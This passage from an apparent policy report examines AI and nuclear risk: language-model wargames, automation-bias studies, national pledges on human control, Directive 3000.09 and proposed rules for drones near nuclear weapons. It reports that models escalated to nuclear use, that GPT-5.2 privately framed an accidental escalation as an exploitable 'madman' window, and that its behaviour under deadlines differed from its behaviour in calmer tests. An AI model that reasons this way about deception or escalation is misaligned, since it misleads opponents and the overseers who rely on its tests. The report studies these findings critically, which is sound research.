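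RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which seems to contradict the British survey. Both results make sense if deterrence depends on convincing an opponent that a response will follow. The death of a crew would be hard to ignore, and an automated launch system can respond without anyone having to choose. An ordinary uncrewed patrol boat has neither advantage, so its owner might be tempted to announce that it fires automatically at anything that comes too close. This would make the threat more believable, but a sensor fault could then start a battle.

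### Language models as national leaders

Two early experiments put language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in the place of governments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) had several models choose actions from a fixed list in simplified conflicts, and the models tended to escalate. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. In their scenario, a new weapon firing automatically had caused Chinese casualties by mistake, and the players had to recommend what to do next. The models were significantly more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, according to a summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

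Both experiments used models that are now old. Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, also objects that such studies usually involve single decisions or very simple rewards, so the players cannot build a reputation or learn from each other.

Models sometimes play more cautiously than people, as an AI did in *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute. The AI and a human team each played the American National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The human team decided not to defend two small islands by force, but it escorted ships through China's blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down against the human team and invaded Taiwan in the game against the AI. This single comparison is weak evidence, but it shows that caution can also end in war, so counting aggressive moves is a poor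 measure of danger.

### What Payne counted as nuclear use

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 in total. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The simulation assigned each action a number, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

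The study's best-known result is that 20 of its 21 games, or 95 percent, involved tactical nuclear use. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne counted a game as involving nuclear use if either side took an action numbered 450 or higher, but two of the six actions in that range are worded as threats.

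| Number | Description in the simulation | Does a weapon explode? |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | Yes |
| 575 | Nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland | Yes |
| 725 | Several tactical strikes, with a threat of strategic ones | Yes |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender | No |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike as a last warning | No |
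| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | Yes |

The distinction matters most for Claude, whose highest action was exactly 850 in 10 of its 14 games, and less for the headline figure. Payne reports only three occasions when a side threatened the opponent's cities before either had used a nuclear weapon. Even if no weapon exploded later in those games, 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent, would still have included a nuclear strike.

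Some strikes may also have been accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear signalling level or above, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. A demand backed by a nuclear threat could thus become a tactical strike. Accidents produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

The rules encouraged escalation as well. The side that took the higher action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities brought only limited gains until one side had used a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than conceding. But a side that conceded would usually have lost territory to an opponent who took any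 higher action, so the scoring may explain much of the models' failure to concede.

GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is more troubling. It took actions numbered 450 or higher in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne concedes that he cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios that had one. In one of those scenarios, leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Still, somebody who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

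The accidents also bear on a collision between a drone and a bomber. After an accident, only the side responsible knew that it was unintended, while its opponent saw an ordinary escalation. The models could have publicly explained the accident. In some of their private reasoning, they instead treated it as useful. GPT-5.2 wrote that it "provides a 'madman' window" because the opponent might now think GPT-5.2 unpredictable. A government whose drone rams a bomber could be tempted to do the same, especially if it doubts that anyone would believe an apology.

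The percentages are rough because they come from only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three models. The study is good evidence that these models could escalate to nuclear use when a game rewarded it, but not of how often they would do so in a game with different rewards.

### Where the escalation comes from

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment with a redesigned game. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had AI players lead Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words.

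In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided even the demonstrations. In the third, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson therefore suspect that the goals set by a game cause the escalation, rather than something in the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to the texts that models are trained on, which contain much more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model might draw on the texts about coercion only when it is given an ambitious goal.

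The Livermore experiment cannot settle the matter because it had only a few runs of each version and differed from Payne's by both leaving goals open and letting players invent their moves. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying those two features separately. They also warn that repetition alone will not reveal a model's bias, because a thousand runs of a biased model give a precise but wrong answer.

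A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In the analysts' Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis might therefore play a similar crisis well but do badly in one involving drones, where it has no precedent to repeat.

### Trusting a machine's identification

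Automation bias includes errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for commission errors in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI system then suggested an identification, and respondents could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still being tested.

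People's tendency to follow the machine varied with their knowledge of AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. A short introductory course in AI could therefore make a drone operator less careful.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of cases and the comparison group in 9 percent.

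Those percentages understate the problem because they include cases where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of cases, but this figure probably exaggerates distrust. They say they counted cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. However, 702 people had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about 45 percent of those rounds. That makes roughly 1,580 cases of advice of any kind, close to the 1,592 cases they counted. Their count therefore seems to include cases where the advice agreed with the first answer. If so, many of the supposed rejections were people keeping an answer that was already right.

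The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly tested as when it was still being tested, whether it was a human or an AI. The young members of the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. Training may explain this, but the groups differed in other ways. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is little better than guessing. The public also answered in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they do not claim to have shown that West Point's training caused it.

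Real operators may do worse than the cadets. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and no air force would field such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate. This is consistent with the behavior of the American pilots, who stopped wanting to see every detail once they were comfortable with their drones.

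### What carries over to an escort or patrol vehicle

An escort drone usually runs on software for navigation, recognising objects and following set rules. Unlike Payne's models, it does not compose arguments about national credibility, so the rate of nuclear use in his games is not an estimate of how often an escort would fire. The studies of language models apply more directly to a headquarters, where a model might summarise reports of a collision or suggest a response. Militaries already use other kinds of AI for such work. According to Kahn and colleagues, the United States used its Maven system in the war against Iran to get information about targets to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

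The possible effect of goals does apply to escort drones whose software learns by trial and error. If engineers reward such a drone in simulation only when the bomber survives, it may learn to cross borders and shoot early, because neither lowers its reward. The cause would be simpler than whatever happened to Red in the Livermore game, but the engineers would have made the same mistake. A drone that follows fixed rules cannot learn such a habit, though its rules may still fail to account for borders.

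GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines is a reason to test an escort drone in bad conditions as well as calm ones. The drone's behaviour might change for an entirely different reason, such as a rule that allows riskier manoeuvres when fuel runs low, but testers would also miss that change if every trial took place in good weather with a working radio.

The aircraft-identification experiments most closely resemble an escort mission, since a remote supervisor may also have only seconds to accept or reject what the software reports. If the software misidentified one aircraft in 50 and the supervisor accepted 8 percent of those errors, as the cadets did, about one identification in 600 would still be wrong after the supervisor's review.

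That calculation works only if the supervisor can see the aircraft without relying on the software. In the harder rounds of the experiment, one of the three features was completely hidden and people often could not check the advice, so Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their main comparison. An escort mission under jamming would often resemble those rounds. If supervisors see only the software's label, their approval adds almost no protection.

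The experiments did not test errors of omission, which matter most for a person on the loop. For example, a supervisor watching four drones may be waiting for an alert when false navigation signals cause one to drift towards a border. The drone's software calculates that it is on course, so it gives no warning. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing trained operators several hours of otherwise uneventful flight and measuring how long they take to notice the drift.

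## What states have promised, and what the rules leave out

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statements barely limit drones that fly beside nuclear-armed bombers or follow missile submarines. American rules on autonomous weapons and older agreements on military encounters apply to some of these vehicles, with large exceptions. Analysts have proposed rules to fill the gaps, but some NATO governments are considering giving machines more freedom to choose targets.

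### Pledges on nuclear use

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that the main nuclear powers declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements from the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and from India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea.

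| Statement | What people are to control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper for the treaty's review conference, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision, through "positive human actions" | Statute, worded as a statement of policy |
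| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | China's own policy |
| India at the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | India's own policy |
| US report to the 2026 review conference | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | US policy |
| Russia's report to the same conference | The "field of nuclear weapons", where human judgement plays "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | Russia's own policy |
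| France's report to the same conference | As in the 2022 paper | French policy |
| Pakistan's submission to the UN | Decisions on nuclear use | Support for a principle |

Biden and Xi made the narrowest promise. A government could let software detect an attack, pick the targets and recommend a strike, and still keep that promise if a leader gave the order. The 2022 paper also covers the work of informing the decision, but it does not mention AI, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, describes the international consensus as an agreement in principle rather than in practice.

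The American wording has changed slightly. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its May 2026 report, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions, but dropped the reference to critical actions. The change may be only editorial, but a government that wanted to automate more could claim that one person somewhere in the process was enough.

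A month later President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It cancelled Biden's memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex that might.

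Section 1638 remains law, and a president cannot cancel it by memorandum. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes more of its wording: the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the way weapon systems work, the way messages from commanders are checked or the requirement for human action. This comes closer to covering an escort drone than the other American promises do, because a lawyer could argue that software capable of ramming a nuclear-armed bomber compromises a safeguard. But the passage does not define a safeguard or set a penalty, so it would be of little use in stopping a drone programme.

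Congress set a firmer rule in the 1980s, when it required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences, according to Depp and Scharre (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. They suggest using that law as a model for nuclear weapons. A bill of April 2023 would have barred funding for any system that launched nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control".

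In December 2024 Russia told the UN that terms such as "meaningful human control" had no clear definition in international law and did not belong in international agreements. The phrase is vague, though the objection also suits a government that wants few outside constraints. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), finds that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it must cover.

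India's phrase "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include a decision to move or arm them, though India has not said so explicitly. Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to human control, said it supported the principle and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it, which is slightly less than a promise about its own weapons. Pakistan has also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, which came out of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea and repeats the language of the 2022 paper.

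### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. These systems warn of an attack, connect leaders with their forces and carry their orders. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

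All the nuclear weapon states voted against the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The resolution is broader than their own promises. A state can keep a person in charge of the launch decision while software routes messages or sorts radar signals, and the resolution might require human control over those tasks too. It also reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, a position that countries relying on these weapons may not want to endorse.

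The United States had a more general reason to vote no. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the vote as consistent with Washington's outlook on developing advanced AI models. The administration's June 2026 memorandum makes faster adoption of AI its first aim. The United States and Russia also voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed 167 to 5. Britain, France and China neither opposed that resolution nor abstained, so their reluctance over the nuclear resolution probably came more from its nuclear content than from any dislike of UN talks on military AI.

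General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. This one did place the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

### What the pledges allow an escort to do

If a drone escorting a French Rafale destroys a radar before the president has decided whether to use nuclear weapons, France has still kept its promise, because nobody has made or carried out a nuclear decision. The promise would also hold if a robot shot a police officer outside a weapons store, or if a drone followed a missile submarine until the crew believed an attack was coming.

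The word "informing" might cover part of an escort drone's work. If the drone reports that enemy fighters are attacking the bomber, and the report reaches the president, its software has helped to inform a nuclear decision. Depp and Scharre ask whether the American promise covers only the actions immediately around the president or also those further down the chain of command. Shanahan worries about this indirect influence. Conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence systems can shape what leaders believe during a crisis, and the leaders may not know that AI was involved. Even read broadly, "informing" would cover only the drone's report, and the drone could still fire without a person's approval.

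Two other statements may be broader. Britain promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, which should include weapons on patrol that nobody has decided to use. Putting a warhead on a drone that might lose contact would be hard to reconcile with that promise, but the promise would not obviously restrict a drone without a warhead. China's phrase "all relevant weapons systems" could include an armed escort, but China decides which systems are relevant.

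One argument for keeping the pledges narrow is that nuclear-armed states agree that a person should decide on nuclear use but disagree about autonomous weapons in general. A pledge that also covered every conventional drone that might meet a nuclear-armed vehicle would apply to much of modern naval and air warfare, because so many ships and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Some governments would then probably refuse to make the pledge at all. A separate rule for vehicles near nuclear weapons would avoid that problem, but no state has publicly adopted one.

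### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Both must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always require a human in the loop. When the department published the current version, an official said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

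The operator's instructions determine which category applies. An escort is semi-autonomous if the operator tells it to attack one particular flight of enemy fighters. It is autonomous if the operator tells it to destroy whatever air-defence radars it finds along a route, because under the directive, choosing a general type of target does not count as selecting a target.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military uses them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the official in charge of research at the first approval and the official in charge of acquisition at the second. They check that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or ask an operator. They also check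 for safeguards against tampering, tests against an enemy who adapts, and a way to detect later changes that could cause failures.

These checks, especially the limit on area, would suit an escort well. But many escorts and guards would not need review by senior officials, because the directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles and exempts several kinds of armed ones from that review.

| Uncrewed vehicle | What the 2023 directive requires |
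|---|---|
| Unarmed scout, or unarmed vehicle following a submarine | Nothing |
| Escort that only jams radars | No senior review, if the jamming is non-lethal |
| Supervised escort that fires only to stop a sudden or massed attack on a crewed bomber | Probably no senior review |
| Escort that finds and destroys radars of its own choosing | Senior review before development and before use |
| Supervised gun at a staffed weapons store | No senior review if it stops only attacking drones or other equipment; review if it may choose to fire at people |

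The exemptions are sensible. A ship may face more missiles than its crew can approve as targets, so the directive makes it easier to field defences that a person supervises and can stop. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and legal reviews, and the people who use them must follow safety rules and the law of war.

The exemption depends on what the weapon defends and what it shoots at, so a drone defending a crewed bomber gets the same treatment whether the bomber carries nuclear or conventional weapons. Nuclear safety rules also apply to the bomber, but they cover the warhead and the aircraft that carries it. The directive doesn't require officials to consider how an opponent would interpret a shot fired from beside a nuclear weapon.

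Two further provisions could weaken the review. The deputy secretary of defence may waive it in cases of urgent military need, and a nuclear crisis would very likely qualify. A weapon's classification also depends partly on how the military intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. The directive would require a new review if commanders changed that use, but they might be able to make the change just by switching a setting on the drone.

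Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and required annual reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says this is the first time the directive has had a fixed schedule for revision. Just Security still called the update pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department has finished it since. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the latest revision. Annual reviews would make it easier to add or remove a rule for drones near nuclear weapons.

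A report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, gives some reason to doubt that good rules would be enough. The report, published on 14 October 2026, examined ten of the more than 300 Pentagon projects that use AI. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anybody would monitor the project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo rather than a formal instruction. Still, a drone escort would need the continuous monitoring that those three officials were unsure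 about.

### The 2023 declaration and its missing clause

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including unarmed vehicles. States that endorse it agree, for example, that they should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 40 countries had joined the United States by November 2023, according to Depp and Scharre. Russia and China have not endorsed the declaration, and it is not legally binding.

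The first draft included a request that governments keep human control over "all actions critical to" nuclear decisions, in the same terms as the 2022 paper. Shanahan reports that the final text does not mention nuclear weapons. Perhaps the drafters hoped that more states would sign a text without a nuclear clause. The 2024 *Blueprint for Action*, which the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed, restored the clause.

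Restoring the clause to the declaration would have strengthened the promise about launch decisions, but it would have done little about autonomous systems operating near nuclear weapons. An autonomous escort can shoot down a fighter without taking any part in a decision on nuclear use. The declaration still includes a more useful provision, the ability to switch off a misbehaving system, but heavy jamming may make it impossible to send that command to a drone.

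### Encounter rules written for crews

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after their ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years. The agreement requires commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations and forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. It also bans shining searchlights at a ship's bridge, as US forces had done to B-59. The two navies agreed to meet every year to discuss complaints.

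The definitions leave out most drones. The agreement defines an aircraft as a military *manned* aircraft, and a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. One could argue that a large uncrewed vessel counts as a naval auxiliary, because that category does not explicitly require a crew, but the rule is not clear.

In March 2023, according to the United States, a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. Read literally, the 1972 agreement did not require the Russian pilot to take care around the Reaper, because the drone did not count as an aircraft under its terms. The two defence ministers spoke by phone the next day, the Pentagon released video from the drone's camera, and no fighting followed. The case is mildly reassuring about collisions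 between nuclear powers, but the Reaper was alone. A similar collision beside a nuclear-armed bomber would have worried both governments more.

The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, also between Washington and Moscow, covers more. It defines an aircraft as any military aircraft except a spacecraft, which appears to include drones. It deals with accidental entry into the other country's territory, harmful use of lasers, and interference with command networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. If Russia jammed an American drone's control link and the drone then hit a bomber, the United States could reasonably complain under the rule on interference. The two sides may also designate areas where their forces must take special care.

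However, the 1989 procedures rely heavily on communication. If an aircraft strays across a border, the two sides are supposed to make contact and arrange for it to leave or land. An uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link to its operators cannot take part in that exchange, although its owner could program it to broadcast a prepared message and follow simple instructions. The defending side would still have to decide whether to believe the message. The agreement also does not bind China, France or Britain.

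American and Chinese forces have looser arrangements. In 2014 both navies joined other Pacific navies in adopting the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and manoeuvres. The two defence ministries also signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters that year and added rules for meetings between aircraft in 2015. One of these rules asks aircrew not to use rude language or unfriendly gestures, which is useful for pilots, who do provoke each other, but not for drones. Neither arrangement has specific rules for encounters between two uncrewed vehicles. When a Chinese crew took an American underwater drone in 2016, the two governments had to settle the matter through talks.

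| Agreement | Who takes part | Uncrewed vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | United States and Russia | Excludes uncrewed aircraft; unclear for vessels |
| Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | United States and Russia | Appears to include them, but the procedures need somebody to answer |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China | No specific rules |
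| US-Chinese memorandum, 2014 and 2015 | United States and China | Some rules make sense only for crews |

### Proposals for new rules

**No warheads on recoverable drones.** Depp and Scharre want the United States to declare that it will never put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed vehicle that can return from a flight or patrol. They allow missiles, since people have already decided on a strike when they launch one, but they would not trust a patrolling drone's software and radio links with a warhead. In 2017 the US Army lost contact with a small drone in southern Arizona, which then flew more than 600 miles to Denver. The incident shows how far a vehicle can travel after its operators lose contact with it, but not how often a nuclear bomber would fail, because the army drone was far simpler.

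The United States could make this promise alone and would give up little by doing so, because senior officers are already reluctant to put nuclear weapons on drones and the Air Force plans to fly the B-21 with a crew of two. Depp and Scharre hope that explaining the danger would influence other states, and they think American restraint on anti-satellite weapons that scatter debris might have a similar effect.

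If a ban covered only recoverable vehicles, Russia could argue that it does not apply to Poseidon, which is not meant to come back. A better rule would require every nuclear weapon to stay on a crewed vehicle or at a guarded site until someone with authority has ordered its use. This would allow missiles and a Poseidon launched after such an order, but would forbid a Poseidon waiting alone at sea.

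**An agreement on autonomous incidents.** In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 one. The think-tank wargame about collisions between American and Chinese drones led to a similar call for rules. Such an agreement could set minimum distances, forbid simulated attacks and require each side to tell the other how its drones behave after losing contact. If drones had to stay five kilometres from crewed military aircraft, a drone closing at 250 metres a second would take 20 seconds to cover that distance after its position data froze, which might give the pilot time to turn away.

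The annual meetings may matter as much as the distances. After a collision, a navy would have a better chance of proving it was an accident if it could show the other side its drone's track. But it would need to have procedures for sharing the track in place before the collision, when neither government was under pressure.

States could agree to keep uncrewed vehicles away from missile submarine bases, bomber airfields and weapons stores. Suppose guards see 50 drones near a base in a year and one is hostile. If a ban kept 40 of the harmless ones away, one of the remaining ten would be hostile, and guards could take each alarm more seriously.

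Defenders might also take an intrusion too seriously. Under the ban, a friendly drone that drifted into the area after losing its navigation signal would look more threatening than it does now. The closed area should therefore be large enough for defenders to warn the owner and wait for an answer. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would need 20 minutes to cross a zone 50 kilometres deep, but defenders would have that time only if the drone started outside the zone. Ukraine launched its attack on Russia's bombers from trucks close to the runways. A state that is already at war would also ignore the ban.

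A drone could identify itself as uncrewed, and perhaps as unarmed, by showing a particular light or transmitting a code. A pilot who detected the signal would know not to take silence or an odd turn as a deliberate insult. Marking is easiest for drones around bases and for vessels on the surface. An underwater drone would have to make a noise to identify itself, which would defeat its purpose if it was guarding a hidden submarine.

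Marking could also invite attacks. If a government announces that an escort has no crew, an opponent may think it safe to shoot the escort down as a warning. China made a similar misjudgment in RAND's wargame when it attacked uncrewed vehicles. An incidents agreement would need to protect marked drones from attack in peacetime, or their owners would have little reason to mark them.

### Verification, secrecy and lost advantage

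Such agreements are hard to verify, as critics point out. An inspector can count missile tubes but can't tell what software a drone runs by looking at it. No state is likely to give a rival the code for its bomber escorts, and a drone's owner can replace the software after the inspection.

Rules about conduct avoid much of this difficulty. The 1972 agreement requires each navy to keep its captains from doing certain things that the other side can see, without having to prove what they are thinking. Radar can measure whether a drone stayed five kilometres away, and a government that often broke the rule would be easy to identify. The evidence would be much poorer underwater, where neither side could prove from a faint sound that a particular drone had followed its submarine. A complaint might also reveal how well the complaining side's sonar works.

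A ban on warheads aboard drones would also be hard to check, because satellite images cannot show what is inside a bomb bay. Depp and Scharre suggest that a state might send out a nuclear-armed drone as a signal during a crisis. A signal has to be visible, so a secret violation would not serve that purpose. The ban would do less to stop a state from secretly placing weapons close to a target, and inspectors checking crewed carriers in port could learn only whether some weapons were missing.

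If the United States asked for a closed area around a patch of ocean, it would also show Russia where to look for missile submarines. It could limit closed areas to bases everyone already knows about, or make them so large and numerous that they revealed little. But large areas at sea would force other navies to stop using drones there for ordinary work. Agreements are therefore more practical around ports and airfields than around submarines on patrol, even though many submarine crews would feel safer if agreements covered their patrols.

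Governments may also refuse because they want to keep the advantage the rule would take away. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, doubted that the United States would give up its ability to find enemy missile submarines. A partial rule might have a better chance. For example, the two sides could keep their sensors but agree not to trail each other's missile submarines with drones in peacetime. That would not protect the submarines in a war, when Posen's danger is greatest, and each side would suspect the other of practising. But it might prevent a frightening encounter from making an early crisis worse.

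Pressure for fewer limits is growing in conventional warfare. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said, "Our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO states are debating similar changes. In Ukraine, drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. On 30 September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply such systems across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

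The British official's argument is strong at the front line, where a drone that must wait for permission over a jammed radio may be useless against an enemy whose drones need no permission. Britain could let drones attack tanks without waiting for permission and still keep its promise about nuclear weapons, because that promise covers political control of the nuclear weapons.

Near nuclear weapons, though, an adversary's lack of restraint is a weaker reason to copy it. If a British drone makes Russia believe that its missile submarines are under attack, Britain is in danger too, whatever Russia's own drones are allowed to do. A stricter rule for these encounters would therefore be worth having even if only one side adopted it. The drawback is that an escort that waits for permission may fail to protect a submarine or bomber. How much protection to give up is a military judgement that a state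 can make without a treaty. Su and colleagues recommend starting with small, achievable steps, such as talks in which nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. Britain could begin on its own by deciding whether any new freedom for drones to choose targets applies near missile submarines.

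## How a machine's decision rules could treat nuclear weapons

A state that wants stricter rules for its drones near nuclear weapons has to write them in a form software can apply. The software can weigh the expected harm of each proposed action or check the action against fixed prohibitions. The ethical governor, a prototype by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, does both.

### Weighing one shot

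In this invented encounter, State A is in a crisis with State B, and A's crewed bomber is circling over international waters with nuclear weapons aboard. A's president has not ordered an attack. An armed escort drone detects an unknown aircraft 90 kilometres from the bomber and closing at 300 metres a second. The drone's software labels it a hostile fighter. The aircraft belongs to a type that can carry nuclear weapons. It could fire a missile at the bomber from 30 kilometres, so it will be in range in 200 seconds.

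To calculate expected harm, a program multiplies each possible harm by its probability. Here it must estimate how much firing would improve the bomber's chance of survival and how much it would add to the chance of a nuclear exchange. Suppose the designers rate an exchange as a million times worse than losing the bomber. If the bomber is certain to be lost unless the drone fires, and certain to survive if it does, firing reduces expected harm only if it adds less than one in a million to the chance of an exchange. If firing improves the bomber's chance of survival by only 30 percentage points, the limit falls to three in ten million.

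The factor of a million is a moral judgement that somebody has to enter into the program. If only deaths count, a nuclear exchange that killed two million people would be a million times worse than the loss of a two-person crew. If the exchange killed 200 million instead, the limit would be a hundred times stricter.

False alarms tighten the limit further. Suppose one unknown contact in 1,000 is hostile and the sensor software is wrong 1 percent of the time, about hostile and harmless aircraft alike. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of its 1,098 alarms are correct. Firing on an alarm therefore has at most a 9 percent chance of saving the bomber, and the acceptable added risk of an exchange drops to about one in 11 million.

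A second sensor with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. Alarms raised by both would be right about 91 percent of the time. A radar and an infrared camera might come close to independence, but two programs trained on the same pictures probably would not. An alarm's reliability also depends on the share of contacts that are hostile. If war broke out and one contact in ten was hostile, a single sensor's alarms would be right about 92 percent of the time. A program still using the peacetime share would then hold back too often, and one that switched to the wartime share by mistake would be far too ready to fire.

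### Three million trials

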